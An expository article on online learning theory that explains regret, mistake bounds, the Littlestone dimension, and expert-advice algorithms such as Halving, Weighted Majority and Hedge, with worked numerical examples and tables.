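# Online learning and regret bounds: guarantees that hold for any sequence of data

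## What can be promised when data follow no fixed distribution?

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies learners that predict one case at a time and are told the right answer after each prediction. Weather forecasters and spam filters work this way. The theory is distinctive because its bounds on error hold for every possible sequence of data, whatever process produced it.

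Most other guarantees in machine learning assume that data are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that every example, past or future, is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. If so, and if the sample is large enough, a rule that a learner picks from a limited family will very probably do about as well on later cases as it did on the sample. The assumption fails in ordinary use when customers' habits change (drift), when a model's outputs influence the data that arrive next (feedback), or when an opponent deliberately changes the data, as a spammer does by rewording a message until the filter lets it through. The i.i.d. guarantee then no longer gives any bound on later performance, even a weaker one.

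In a 2026 foreword to Orabona's (2019) textbook, *Online Learning*, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi describes statistical learning and online learning as views of one problem from different angles. Statistical learning separates training from testing, while online learning interleaves them.

### The online protocol

Online learning takes the form of a game between a learner and an adversary over T rounds. In the version that Shalev-Shwartz (2012), in *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization*, sets out, round t has four steps:

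1. The learner receives an input xₜ, such as today's weather measurements.
2. The learner makes a prediction pₜ, such as "rain tomorrow".
3. The adversary reveals the true outcome yₜ.
4. The learner suffers a loss ℓ(pₜ, yₜ), which measures how far the prediction missed.

For yes/no questions, the loss is usually 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the learner's total loss over all rounds is its number of mistakes. Every round counts, including the first, when the learner knows nothing. Orabona points out that "overfitting" has no meaning in this setting, and that nobody can tune a parameter on validation data, because there is only one stream and the learner passes through it once.

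*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes the classical model as stateless, meaning that an action affects only the current round's payoff. The model is therefore a poor description of irreversible harm, in which a mistake also affects later rounds.

### Why no absolute promise is possible

No learner can guarantee a low error rate, such as at most 5%, on every sequence. Suppose the outcomes are flips of a fair coin. Whatever has happened so far, any prediction of the next flip is wrong with probability one half, so the expected number of mistakes over T rounds is T/2. Since all 2ᵀ sequences of flips are equally likely, every learner errs in exactly half of the rounds when averaged over all sequences.

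Two coin flips are enough to check this. Take a learner that predicts 1 first and then repeats the last outcome. It makes one mistake on the sequence 00, two on 01, one on 10 and none on 11, which is four mistakes in eight predictions. Rakhlin and Sridharan (2016) conclude in *A Tutorial on Online Supervised Learning with Applications to Node Classification* that a low error rate on some sequences is always offset by a higher one on others. If all sequences matter equally, no learner is better than any other.

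Possible sequences usually don't all matter equally. In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon built machines at Bell Labs that played matching pennies against people and, by some accounts, guessed their choices more than half the time. People leave patterns even when they try to be random, and a learner can do well on sequences with patterns if it is allowed to do badly on others.

In 1965, Thomas Cover proved which error rates a learner can achieve when the data may be any sequence of length T. Suppose each sequence is assigned a tolerated share of mistakes, and changing a single outcome never changes that share by more than 1/T. Some randomised learner matches these shares exactly, in expectation, if and only if they average one half over all sequences. A learner can therefore promise fewer mistakes on some sequences only by allowing more on others.

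Rakhlin and Sridharan give a good example of how to set the tolerated share of mistakes for each sequence. They take the share that the better of two constant rules, "always 0" or "always 1", would make, and add a small term proportional to 1/√T. For a suitable constant, these tolerances satisfy Cover's condition. If 30% of the outcomes turn out to be 1, the learner errs about 30% of the time, even without advance information about which outcome would be rarer or by how much. The promise is now relative, in that the learner does nearly as well as the better of the two rules.

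### Regret against a comparator class

The general version replaces the two constant rules with a comparator class H, the set of fixed rules, experts or policies against which one measures the learner. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best comparator in hindsight:

Regret = Σₜ ℓ(pₜ, yₜ) − min over h in H of Σₜ ℓ(h(xₜ), yₜ)

For example, suppose a learner forecasts the weather for ten days, and the class contains "always rain" and "always dry". Each day, the learner forecasts whichever outcome has been more common so far, or rain if they are tied.

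| Day | Outcome | Learner's forecast | Learner's loss | Loss of "always rain" | Loss of "always dry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dry | rain | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | rain | dry | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | rain | rain | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | dry | rain | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | rain | rain | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | rain | rain | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | rain | rain | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | dry | rain | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | rain | rain | 0 | 0 | 1 |
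| 10 | rain | rain | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The best comparator is "always rain" with 3 mistakes, so the learner's regret is 4 − 3 = 1, or 0.1 per day.

Adding a third rule to the class, "dry on every fourth day, otherwise rain", which errs only on day 1, raises the learner's regret from 1 to 3, although its forecasts have not changed. If the class contained all 1,024 possible ten-day forecasts, one of them would fit perfectly, regret would equal total loss, and the coin-flip impossibility would apply again. The meaning of a regret bound therefore depends largely on the choice of class. A learner can have small regret against a class of bad rules and still predict terribly. Regret can also be negative, since a learner that changes its forecasts may beat every fixed rule.

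In the realizable case, some rule in the class makes no errors, and the natural guarantee is a mistake bound, a limit on the learner's total errors that holds for every such sequence. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, proved mistake bounds that do not grow with the number of examples. In the agnostic case, theorists don't assume that a perfect rule exists, and the guarantee is a bound on regret.

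The usual target is sublinear regret, meaning total regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so that regret per round tends to zero. A learner with this property is called "no-regret", which is somewhat misleading because its total regret can still grow. If regret is √T, for example, it is 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so the average falls from 0.01 to 0.001 per round while the total rises tenfold. Subconstant regret is a far stricter target, since it requires total regret itself to tend to zero as the horizon T grows. The difference hardly matters for weather forecasts, but it matters a great deal where one mistake could be catastrophic.

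### Why the learner must randomise

The majority learner did well on the sequence in the table, but it does badly on some others. Suppose the days alternate between dry and rainy, starting with dry. On day 1 the record is tied, so the learner forecasts rain and is wrong. On day 2 the record has more dry days, so it forecasts dry and is wrong again. On day 3 the record is tied again, and the cycle repeats. Over ten days the learner makes ten errors and each constant rule makes five, so the regret is 5.

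An adversary can force any deterministic learner to have regret that grows linearly with the number of rounds T, even against a class of only two constant rules. Shalev-Shwartz gives the argument and credits it to Cover. The learner's next prediction follows from the past, so the adversary can work it out and supply the opposite outcome in every round. The learner therefore makes T mistakes. One of the two rules agrees with the majority of outcomes and makes at most T/2 mistakes, so the regret is at least T/2.

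Realizability would exclude such a sequence, but it is a strong assumption. A milder solution is to let the learner randomise. It chooses a probability pₜ of answering 1 and then draws its answer. The adversary may know the learner's algorithm and the results of its earlier coin flips, but must choose the outcome without seeing the current flip. Otherwise, it could again supply the opposite answer every time, and randomising would not help.

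Predicting with a fair coin gives T/2 expected mistakes on every sequence, which means a regret of T/2 on an unbroken run of rain. The probability of each prediction has to change gradually with past outcomes, without the sudden switches that made the majority learner fail. The standard method is Hedge, which shifts weight towards the experts with smaller past losses. For a finite class of |H| rules, Shalev-Shwartz states a bound of √(0.5 · ln|H| · T) on expected regret. With two rules and 10,000 rounds, that is about 59 mistakes.

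Coin flips also show that such a bound cannot be much smaller. Over 10,000 fair flips, any learner makes 5,000 mistakes on average. But heads and tails rarely come up equally often, and always predicting the side that came up more often gives about 40 fewer mistakes on average. So for any learner, there is some sequence on which its regret is at least about 40.

The learner needs to flip coins because it must commit to yes or no. Orabona opens with a different game, which a deterministic learner can win. Each round, the learner guesses a number between 0 and 1, the adversary reveals its own number, and the loss is the squared difference. If the learner guesses the average of the adversary's previous numbers, its regret never exceeds 4 + 4 ln T after T rounds, even if the adversary picks each number after seeing the guess. For 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 41, or 0.004 per round.

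The proof compares the learner with an imaginary player whose average also includes the current round's number. A lemma of Hannan's shows that this player does at least as well as the best fixed guess. The real learner is always one number behind, but by round t a single number can move the average only by an amount of order 1/t, so being behind adds at most 4/t to the learner's loss in that round. The sum of these additions grows at most logarithmically with the number of rounds. The argument requires only that the best guess move slowly, so it holds even if future numbers don't resemble past ones.

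### What the adversary stands for

A regret bound holds for every sequence exactly when it holds for the worst one, and "the adversary" is a name for whatever produces the worst one. For the majority learner, the adversary was the alternating weather. *A Survey of Algorithms and Analysis for Adaptive Online Learning* (2014) notes that the adversary "need not be malicious" and might simply draw losses from a distribution, so the guarantee also covers i.i.d. data as a special case.

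Planning for the worst sequence sometimes wastes effort on cases that never occur, but Orabona observes that the best algorithms keep their worst-case bound and also achieve smaller regret on easy data. Worst-case analysis also reveals failures that experiments miss. Adam, a popular method for training neural networks, performs well on ordinary datasets, but in 2018 researchers presented sequences of losses on which it fails.

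An oblivious adversary fixes the whole sequence in advance, while an adaptive adversary reacts to the learner's past choices. The two are equally dangerous to a deterministic learner, because an oblivious adversary who knows the algorithm can simulate it and choose the worst sequence in advance. Once the learner randomises, the two differ, and so does the meaning of regret. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that regret has a simple interpretation only in the oblivious case. If the adversary adapts, the comparator's total loss is measured on a sequence that the learner's own actions provoked, and a learner who had followed the comparator from the start might have faced a different one.

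### Origins

The concept of regret is older than online learning. Orabona traces it to the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1951 proposed comparing the result of an action with that of the best action for the true state of the world. John Milnor seems to have suggested the name "regret" in the same year, though Savage disliked it as "charged with emotion". In 1957 James Hannan extended the idea to repeated games and constructed a randomised strategy whose expected regret per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

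Hannan was a weather forecaster in the US Army during the Second World War. In an interview with Gilliland and Ramamoorthi (2010), *A Conversation with James Hannan*, he recalled searching old records for days that matched the current one and forecasting what had typically followed. He agreed when the interviewers asked whether this was something like play against the past. Few people took in the details of his 1957 paper, which the interviewers attributed partly to its cryptic notation. Computer scientists rediscovered its results in the 1990s.

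Another route to the same result already existed in Blackwell (1956), *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, which studied games where each round pays a vector of numbers instead of a single number. Blackwell asked when a player can force the average vector towards a chosen convex set, whatever the opponent does. Paxton (2026) restates the answer in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*: the player can do so exactly when, for every half-space containing the set, some randomised choice keeps the expected payoff inside that half-space against every opposing move. The regret result follows when each coordinate measures how much better one constant action would have done, and the chosen set contains all vectors with no positive coordinate. Blackwell pointed out that his theory applied to Hannan's problem, which Hannan told the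 interviewers he had not recognised.

In 1988, Littlestone approached the subject from computer science, counting the worst-case number of mistakes a learner makes while identifying a yes/no function from examples. The learner is deterministic, which Cover's argument permits because the setting is realizable. Littlestone also noted that these bounds don't show how early the mistakes will come, because the adversary controls the order of the examples. The adversary can repeat one familiar example a million times before presenting one that the learner does not know how to answer.

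## How many mistakes are needed to find a perfect rule?

In the realizable case, the class contains a perfect rule, but the learner does not know which one. The adversary still picks the examples and their order, but at least one rule in the class must fit all its answers. As Li, Wang and Ye (2025) point out in *Private Online Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, the adversary need not choose that rule in advance. It can keep several candidates open until the end.

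### Halving

The Halving algorithm is a simple and good strategy based on majority vote. It keeps a list of all rules that agree with every answer so far, and for each new input it predicts whatever most of them predict. After the answer arrives, it removes the rules that were wrong.

Say the class has 16 rules. If the learner makes a mistake, at least half of the listed rules predicted the wrong answer, so removing them leaves at most 8. A second mistake leaves at most 4, a third at most 2 and a fourth only 1. The perfect rule is never removed, so it must be the one left, and the learner cannot make a fifth mistake. With N rules, each mistake still at least halves the list, and the list never becomes empty, so the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes, which means at most 19 for a million rules.

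The proof depends on realizability, since a single wrong label would strike out the perfect rule for good. Noisy labels therefore need other methods.

For some classes, log₂ N is far higher than the number of mistakes needed. For example, there might be a million inputs and a million rules, each of which labels a different input "yes" and all the others "no". Halving predicts "no" until it is wrong, and that one mistake identifies the rule. The number of rules is therefore a poor measure of how hard a class is to learn.

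### Mistake trees and the Littlestone dimension

Littlestone found the right measure by asking how many times in a row an adversary can contradict the learner and still be consistent with some rule. The adversary's plan is a mistake tree. Each internal node holds an input and has two branches, one for the answer 0 and one for the answer 1, so the next input may depend on the answer. A class of rules shatters the tree if, for every path from the root to a leaf, some rule in the class gives the answers along that path.

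The Littlestone dimension of a class is the depth of the deepest complete tree it shatters, where "complete" means all paths are equally long. If the class shatters complete trees of every depth, its dimension is infinite.

A tree of depth d lets the adversary force d mistakes on any deterministic learner. The adversary presents the input at the root, waits for the prediction, declares the opposite answer correct and moves down the matching branch. It repeats this at each node until it reaches a leaf, by which point the learner has made d mistakes. Because the class shatters the tree, some rule in the class gives all of the declared answers, so the sequence is realizable.

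A complete tree of depth d has 2ᵈ leaves, and each leaf needs a different rule, so the dimension of a class of N rules is at most log₂ N, though it can be much smaller. The class of a million rules that each output "yes" on exactly one input has dimension 1, because a "yes" at the first node leaves only one rule, so that branch cannot split again.

### The Standard Optimal Algorithm

Littlestone also showed that a learner can always hold the adversary to d mistakes. His Standard Optimal Algorithm works like Halving, except that it compares the two sides of a vote by their Littlestone dimension and ignores how many rules are on each side:

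1. Start with V, the set of all rules in the class.
2. Receive an input x, and split V into V₀, the rules that answer 0, and V₁, the rules that answer 1.
3. Predict the answer of whichever set has the larger Littlestone dimension. An empty set counts as −1, and a tie may go either way.
4. See the true answer, and keep only the set of rules that gave it.

The proof begins with the fact that V₀ and V₁ cannot both have the same dimension as V. If V had dimension k and both sets did too, each of them would shatter a complete tree of depth k. V would then shatter the tree with x at its root and these two trees as its subtrees. That tree has depth k + 1, which contradicts V having dimension k.

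So at least one of the two sets has a dimension below k. The learner predicts the label whose set has the larger dimension, so a mistake leaves the other set, and the dimension of V falls by at least 1. The dimension starts at d and cannot go below 0, because the perfect rule always stays in V, so the learner makes at most d mistakes. The adversary can force d mistakes, so this is the exact optimum for deterministic learners. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, remark that an exact result like this is unusual, since other dimensions in learning theory typically give the answer only up to constant factors.

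Littlestone constructed a class of nine rules on which Halving can make more mistakes than the Standard Optimal Algorithm. Five of the rules output "yes" on only one input each, and that input is different for each rule. The other four all output "yes" on a sixth input and cover all four combinations of answers on a seventh and eighth. When the sixth input arrives, Halving predicts "no" because five of the nine rules do. If that is wrong, four rules remain and Halving can make two more mistakes, for a total of three. The Standard Optimal Algorithm instead compares the dimensions of the two groups, which are 1 for the five rules and 2 for the four, and predicts "yes". If that is wrong, the five remaining rules allow only one more mistake, for a total of two.

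One drawback of the optimal algorithm is that its predictions, taken over all inputs at once, may not match any single rule in the class. Learners that must always choose a rule from the class, called "proper" learners, can make more mistakes. *Optimal Randomized Proper Online Learning* (2026) proves that the best randomised proper learner makes at most on the order of d log T expected mistakes over T rounds, and that for some classes no randomised proper learner can do better.

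The other drawback is computing time, because the algorithm has to work out Littlestone dimensions in every round. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) build classes whose rules encode the solutions of hard logical puzzles. A learner with unlimited time can identify the puzzle and solve it by brute force. But they prove that for one such class, no fast learner achieves the optimal mistake bound unless fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

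### Thresholds

A threshold rule labels a number "yes" if it is at or above some cut-off, such as the unknown temperature at which an alarm sounds. With N possible cut-offs, learning the right one is a binary search. The adversary does best by asking about the middle of the remaining range, so the Littlestone dimension is log₂ N, rounded down. With 16 cut-offs, the learner makes at most four mistakes.

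Now let the cut-off be any real number between 0 and 1. The adversary starts with the input 1/2. If the learner says "yes", the adversary answers "no", so the cut-off must be above 1/2, and the next input is 3/4. If the learner now says "no", the adversary answers "yes", so the cut-off lies between 1/2 and 3/4, and the next input is 5/8. After T rounds the learner has made T mistakes, and the cut-offs that fit every answer still form an interval of length 1/2ᵀ. The adversary can therefore continue forever, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite and no learner has a finite mistake bound.

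Yet thresholds are among the easiest rules to learn from i.i.d. data. The cut-off lies between the largest "no" and the smallest "yes" seen so far, and later inputs from the same distribution rarely fall into that gap once the sample is large. The relevant measure for i.i.d. data is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For thresholds it is 1, because a single point can get either label, but no threshold labels the lower of two points "yes" and the higher one "no".

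The VC dimension is never larger than the Littlestone dimension. If a class can label k points in every possible way, the adversary can build a complete tree of depth k by asking about those points in the same order on every path. The Littlestone dimension can be larger because the adversary may choose its next question after seeing the last answer. Bisection relies on this, and also on placing inputs with unlimited precision, which a smoothed adversary cannot do.

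### Exact counts for intervals

Many practical rules are intervals, such as the rule that a monitor raises an alarm when a reading falls between two limits. For decades theorists knew the Littlestone dimension of such rules only up to constant factors. Daga and Ramu (2026) determined it exactly in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* and checked the formulas with the proof assistant Lean. On m ordered points, the dimension for a single interval is about 2 log₂(m + 1) minus an amount that varies between 1.6 and 2.7. When m is at least 4, doubling m + 1 adds two mistakes, one for each end of the interval. For unions of up to j intervals, it adds 2j mistakes when m is at least 4j.

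The obvious way to learn an interval is to say "no" until the first "yes" arrives and then search for the two ends separately. Daga and Ramu found that this is not quite optimal. For about half of all sizes below 100,000, an adversary can force it into one extra mistake. To avoid that mistake, the learner must sometimes guess "yes" before it has seen any positive example. On random intervals with points in random order, however, the obvious learner did better:

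| Points | Optimal learner, worst case | Obvious learner, worst case | Optimal learner, random average | Obvious learner, random average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6 | 7 | 3.12 | 2.67 |
| 255 | 14 | 15 | 7.07 | 5.36 |
| 4,095 | 22 | 23 | 10.96 | 8.04 |

A learner that makes one fewer mistake than the obvious learner in the worst case makes almost three more on an average stream of 4,095 points. The obvious learner is therefore probably the better choice when no adversary is expected.

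### The perceptron and margins

The perceptron, a learning algorithm from 1958, shows how a mistake bound can hold for an infinite class of practical interest. Each input is a vector x with a label y of +1 or −1. The learner keeps a weight vector w, which starts at zero, and predicts the sign of w · x. After a mistake it adds yx to w; otherwise w stays the same.

Two conditions give the bound. No input is longer than r, and some vector v of length 1 separates the two labels with a margin ρ, meaning that y(v · x) is at least ρ for every example. Albert Novikoff proved in 1962 that the perceptron then makes at most r²/ρ² mistakes. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2013), in *Perceptron Mistake Bounds*, give a short proof, which tracks w through M mistakes:

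- Each mistake adds at least ρ to v · w, so the length of w is at least Mρ.
- Each mistake adds at most r² to the squared length of w, because w · x pointed the wrong way. The length of w is therefore at most r√M.
- Together these give Mρ ≤ r√M, and so M ≤ r²/ρ².

If r is 1 and the margin is 0.1, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that this bound does not depend on the number of coordinates. Thresholds on [0, 1] are a special case of linear rules, and the margin stops the bisecting adversary by preventing it from placing inputs arbitrarily close to the cut-off. But the margin is an assumption about future data, and often nobody can check it in advance.

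The perceptron's bound can also depend on the number of coordinates through r, because vectors with more coordinates can be longer. Suppose each input lists 1,000 yes/no attributes and the correct answer is "yes" if at least one of three particular attributes is present. The perceptron's bound is then about 13,000 mistakes. Littlestone designed the Winnow algorithm for this situation. It multiplies and divides weights, whereas the perceptron adds and subtracts. Its simplest version doubles some weights and sets others to zero. With k relevant attributes out of n, Winnow makes at most 2k log₂ n + 2 mistakes, which gives a bound of 61 in this example and 121 with a million attributes.

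Neural networks with several layers are harder to learn. *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (2025) bounds the number of mistakes when every neuron in the first hidden layer satisfies a margin condition, but proves that for some networks every learner makes a number of mistakes exponential in the input dimension. *Mistake-bounded online learning with operation caps* (2025) finds that several families of one-layer networks are learnable, but that a learner cannot guarantee finite error with two or more layers, even if the network has only a few neurons.

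### What randomising saves

A learner that randomises its predictions can make fewer than d mistakes in expectation, because the adversary no longer knows which answer to contradict. Filmus and colleagues showed that the smallest expected number of mistakes any learner can guarantee equals the randomised Littlestone dimension of the class. This dimension is half the average length of a walk from the root to a leaf of a tree that the class shatters, where a fair coin picks the branch at each node. The tree need not be complete, and it is chosen to make the average as large as possible.

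The factor of one half comes from an adversary that chooses each answer by coin flip as it moves down the tree, so every learner errs with probability 1/2 at each node. The learner can match this bound by choosing the probability of each prediction so that, whichever answer is right, its expected loss in the round plus the randomised dimension of the remaining rules is at most the randomised dimension before the round.

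The result lies between d/2 and d. For 16 thresholds, Daga and Ramu's formula gives an expected two mistakes, while a deterministic learner may make four. For the million rules that each output "yes" once, randomising barely reduces the number of mistakes. The random walk continues after every "no" and has an average length of almost 2, so the expected number of mistakes is almost 1.

### When one kind of mistake is worse

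All of these bounds count a false "yes" and a false "no" equally. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) study a learned verifier that checks each step of a language model's reasoning. Here, accepting a wrong step is worse than rejecting a correct one, because the model can try again after a rejection. They use the online setting because the verifier's decisions affect what the model writes next, so the steps it checks do not come from a fixed distribution.

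Suppose there are 1,000 candidate verifiers, each rejecting a different one of 1,000 possible steps. Halving accepts every step until it makes one mistake, which identifies the right verifier. A learner that may never accept a wrong step has to reject any step that a remaining candidate rejects, so an adversary can make it reject 999 correct steps in a row.

Balcan and colleagues define a version of the Littlestone dimension that gives the optimal trade-off between the two kinds of error. For N candidate verifiers and at most k wrong acceptances, the total number of mistakes need not exceed the order of N to the power 1/(k + 1). If no wrong acceptances are allowed, the total can reach N − 1, but allowing just one reduces it to about the square root of N or less. Ruling out one kind of error completely can therefore greatly increase the total number of mistakes, even when a perfect rule exists.

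### When the mistakes come

A mistake bound does not limit when the mistakes happen. In the example with 16 thresholds, the adversary can force three mistakes in the first three rounds and then repeat inputs whose answers the learner already knows. At round one million, it can present the one input whose answer is still undetermined and force the fourth mistake. By then the learner has gone 999,996 rounds without a mistake, and its error rate is about three in a million. That record is no evidence about how the learner will do on the next input, because the adversary chooses that input.

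Filmus and colleagues prove that if the best randomised learner is expected to make M mistakes in total, an adversary can force nearly all of them within little more than 2M rounds. For M = 1,000, their formula gives at least 764 expected mistakes in the first 2,001 rounds.

Once the Standard Optimal Algorithm has made all d mistakes, the surviving rules agree on every input, so it will make no more. Before that point, there is usually no way to tell whether the remaining mistakes will ever happen. The algorithm can still identify the inputs on which a mistake is possible, because any answer that all the surviving rules share is certainly right. Every mistake, even one at round one million, therefore happens on an input where the surviving rules disagree and the algorithm makes its best guess.

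## How can a learner match the best of many experts?

Halving works only if some expert is perfect. Otherwise, the learner has to keep experts that make mistakes and, over time, rely most on those that make the fewest. An expert is any source of predictions, such as a person, a fixed rule or another learning algorithm. The learner sees the predictions of all N experts before making its own, and afterwards it sees how well each expert did.

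### Weighted Majority

Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth's Weighted Majority algorithm lowers an expert's weight after a mistake but keeps the expert. Every expert starts with a weight of 1. The learner predicts the answer backed by more total weight, then multiplies the weight of each wrong expert by a fixed number β, where 0 ≤ β < 1. Setting β to 0 gives the Halving algorithm.

Suppose β is 1/2. Whenever the learner errs, the wrong experts held at least half of the total weight, so the total falls to at most three quarters of its previous value. After M mistakes it is at most N(3/4)ᴹ. But an expert that has made m mistakes still has a weight of (1/2)ᵐ, and the total cannot be smaller than that. Solving for M gives

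M ≤ 2.41 (m + log₂ N).

If the best of 100 experts makes 2,000 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, the learner makes at most about 4,830. Moving β closer to 1 lowers the factor of 2.41 towards 2. No deterministic learner can guarantee a factor below 2, because Cover's adversary makes any such learner err at least twice as often as the better of two constant rules.

### Hedge

Randomising removes the factor of 2. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, describe a gambler who is tired of losing on horses and lets his friends bet for him. He splits each race's wager among them according to how well they have done so far, and hopes to do nearly as well as if he had given everything to the luckiest friend. Their algorithm, Hedge, extends Weighted Majority to any losses between 0 and 1. It has one parameter, the learning rate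 η:

1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. In each round, divide each expert's weight by the sum of all the weights. The result is that expert's probability.
3. Draw one expert at random with these probabilities, and follow its advice.
4. See the loss ℓ of every expert, and multiply each expert's weight by e^(−ηℓ).

The table shows three experts, A, B and C, over three rounds. The learning rate is 0.69, so a loss of 1 halves an expert's weight.

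| Round | Weights (A, B, C) | Probabilities | Losses | Learner's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.40 |
| Afterwards | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | Total: 1, 2, 2 | Total: 1.82 |

Expert A is the best, with a total loss of 1, so the learner's expected regret is 0.82. A's mistake in round 2 halved its weight, but A had the largest weight again one round later.

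### Why the sum of the weights limits regret

Bubeck (2011) gives a short proof of Hedge's regret bound in *Introduction to Online Optimization*. The proof tracks W, the sum of all the weights, which starts at N. Let L be the learner's total expected loss and L* the total loss of the best expert.

W can't become very small, because the best expert's weight is part of it. After T rounds that weight is e^(−ηL*), so

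W ≥ e^(−ηL*).

W must also shrink whenever the learner suffers a loss. Each round multiplies W by the average of e^(−ηℓ) over the experts, weighted by the learner's probabilities. If every expert had the same loss m, this average would be exactly e^(−ηm). When the losses differ, it is somewhat larger, but a result called Hoeffding's lemma limits it to e^(−ηm + η²/8), where m is now the learner's expected loss in that round. (The extra term is roughly η²/2 times the variance of the losses, and the variance of a number between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4.) Multiplying over all T rounds gives

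W ≤ N e^(−ηL + η²T/8).

Putting the two inequalities together, taking logarithms and dividing by η leaves

L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The first term is the cost of finding the best expert, which falls if the learner reacts faster. The second is the cost of overreacting to chance, which rises. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, at η = √(8 ln N / T), and the bound is then

Regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2).

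With 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, the best learning rate is about 0.061, so a loss of 1 lowers an expert's weight by about 6%. Each of the two terms is about 76, so regret is at most about 152, or 0.015 per round. A learning rate of 1 would raise the bound to about 1,255, and a rate of 0.001 would raise it to about 4,606. The number of experts matters much less, since with a million experts and the learning rate adjusted to match, the bound is 263.

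This learning rate depends on T, which the learner may not know in advance. Bubeck shows that a rate of 2√(ln N / t) in round t, which decreases over time, gives a regret bound of √(T ln N) for every T. After 10,000 rounds this bound is about 215, roughly 40% higher than the bound when T is known.

### Why no learner can do much better

The coin-flip argument that gave a lower bound of about 40 for two constant rules also works for more experts. If every expert's loss in every round is a fair coin flip, the learner and each expert have the same expected total loss, T/2, but regret compares the learner with the expert that turned out luckiest. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains that this compares the learner's single try with the best of many tries, one for each expert.

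Over 10,000 rounds, the standard deviation of one expert's total loss is 50. On average, the luckiest of 100 such experts finishes about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, or about 125 ahead of the learner. Since this is an average over random sequences, some sequence must cause at least that much regret, so no learner can guarantee regret below about 125. Hedge guarantees regret of at most 152.

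The gap closes as N and T grow. In *How to Use Expert Advice* (1997), Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues proved that for yes/no outcomes, the smallest regret any learner can guarantee is √(T ln N / 2) times a factor that tends to 1 as N and T increase. In *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret* (2015), Orabona and Pal proved a lower bound with the same leading constant for finite N and T. Their explicit formula is less useful for small problems because it is negative for 100 experts and becomes positive only with tens of thousands of them.

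The √T is due to luck. The total of T independent coin flips typically differs from its mean by an amount of order √T, and nobody can tell in advance which expert will benefit. No expert in this example is better than the others in expectation, so the learner's regret would be zero if we measured it against the lowest expected loss of any expert instead of the loss of the luckiest one.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also worked out the exactly optimal strategy for yes/no outcomes. With three experts and four rounds, it limits regret to 17/16, compared with a bound of about 1.48 for Hedge. But computing it takes time exponential in the number of experts. Hedge needs only one multiplication per expert in each round, which makes it the practical choice for any sizeable problem.

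### Smaller regret when some expert is good

In the coin-flip example, even the best expert is wrong almost half of the time. If some expert is nearly always right, a learner can have much less regret. Freund and Schapire prove that if the learner knows in advance that the best expert's loss will be at most L*, a suitable learning rate keeps regret below √(2L* ln N) + ln N. For yes/no outcomes, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues improve this to √(L* ln N) + ½ log₂ N. Their learner also uses weights, but it moves the weighted vote somewhat further from 1/2 before using it as a probability. For 100 experts, the two bounds on regret are:

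| Best expert's total loss | Freund and Schapire | Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 35 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 101 | 71 |
| 5,000 | 219 | 155 |

Neither formula depends on the number of rounds. If the best expert errs 100 times, the learner's regret is at most 25, whether the game lasts ten thousand rounds or ten million. If one expert is perfect, the bound is 3.3 expected mistakes, half of Halving's 6.6.

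A learner rarely knows L*, the best expert's total loss, in advance, but it can start with a low guess. Whenever every expert's loss has exceeded the guess, the learner raises the guess and restarts with equal weights. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that this "doubling trick" increases the regret bound by only a small constant factor.

Later bounds depend on measures of variation instead of the best expert's loss. In *Improved second-order bounds for prediction with expert advice*, Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz (2007) derived sharper bounds of this type for exponential weights, in games where experts can gain as well as lose. According to *Adaptive Online Learning for Gradient-Based Optimizers* (2019), another algorithm, Squint, has a bound of 2√(V ln N) with a well-chosen learning rate. V is the sum, over all rounds, of the squared difference between the learner's expected loss and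 the best expert's loss. Once the learner follows that expert almost all the time, these differences are close to zero and V barely grows, even if the expert has a high loss.

### Log loss and Bayesian mixing

For some losses, regret against N experts need not grow with time. The most important is log loss, which scores a probability forecast as −ln p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of an 80% chance of rain has a loss of 0.22 if it rains and 1.61 if it stays dry.

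The learner runs exponential weights with η = 1 and forecasts the weighted average of the experts' probabilities instead of drawing one expert. Multiplying an expert's weight by e^(−loss) is then the same as multiplying it by the probability that expert gave to the outcome. This is Bayes' rule, and *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) describes the normalised weights as a posterior distribution over the experts.

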